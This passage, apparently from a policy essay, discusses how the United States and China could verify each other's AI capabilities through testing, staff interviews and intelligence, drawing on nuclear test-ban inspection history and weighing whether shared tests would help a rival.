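Suppose Washington thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret model much stronger than the one it offers for testing. If China would offer the same model whether or not it had a stronger one, testing that model leaves the estimate at 20 percent. Suppose also that interviews with staff would expose a secret model half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the interviews reveal nothing, the estimate falls to 11 percent. If a second, equally good and independent method also reveals nothing, it falls to 6 percent. More such checks would reduce it further, but never to zero.

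A test is more useful for deterring an attack than for reassuring a rival, because deterrence requires a state to prove only that one system works. To show that it isn't racing, a state also has to account for its other models, its chips and perhaps its researchers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for the economic or military effects of more capable AI. They concede that two important uses, AI research and cyber operations, may be hard to detect.

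Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with very small explosions. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concludes that without access to Russia's Arctic test site, inspectors cannot determine from physical evidence whether Russia conducts very-low-yield tests there. A secret 150-kiloton test would be easy to detect, but the most powerful AI model in the world might be no easier to detect than any other software.

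### Would a test help the rival?

A shared test could help a rival improve its AI. A simulated network built to test cyberattacks is also a good place to train a model to carry them out. Good elicitation methods are valuable too, as OpenAI's higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges the related danger that research on verification could guide evaders.

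The two sides could limit what they give away by using software flaws that are already public, or by retiring each simulated network after one test. They could also report only whether a model passed an agreed threshold, and keep the records of its attempts private. But a model may have trained on the public flaws, and a pass-or-fail result is harder for outsiders to check than a full record. Sealed hardware would hide the tasks only if the host could not break into it.

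The objection is strongest against a full test of a secret model, because the tester might need to retrain the model and use its own best methods. The two governments could therefore start with a calibration exercise on an open-weight model, where the objection is weakest because both sides already have the weights and could write new tasks together. The 1988 experiment similarly compared ways of measuring an explosion without asking either side to bring its most advanced bomb.

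Rivals would still have to agree on who opens up first. American physicists visited China's Lop Nur nuclear test site ten times between 1990 and 2001. When a Chinese delegation made a return visit to the United States, the Energy Department briefed it at a laboratory instead of letting it see the Nevada test site. Von Hippel (2020), in *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*, writes that China has since had no interest in such openness unless the United States goes first. In AI, Chinese officials could say that China has already gone first, because American testers have examined Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.
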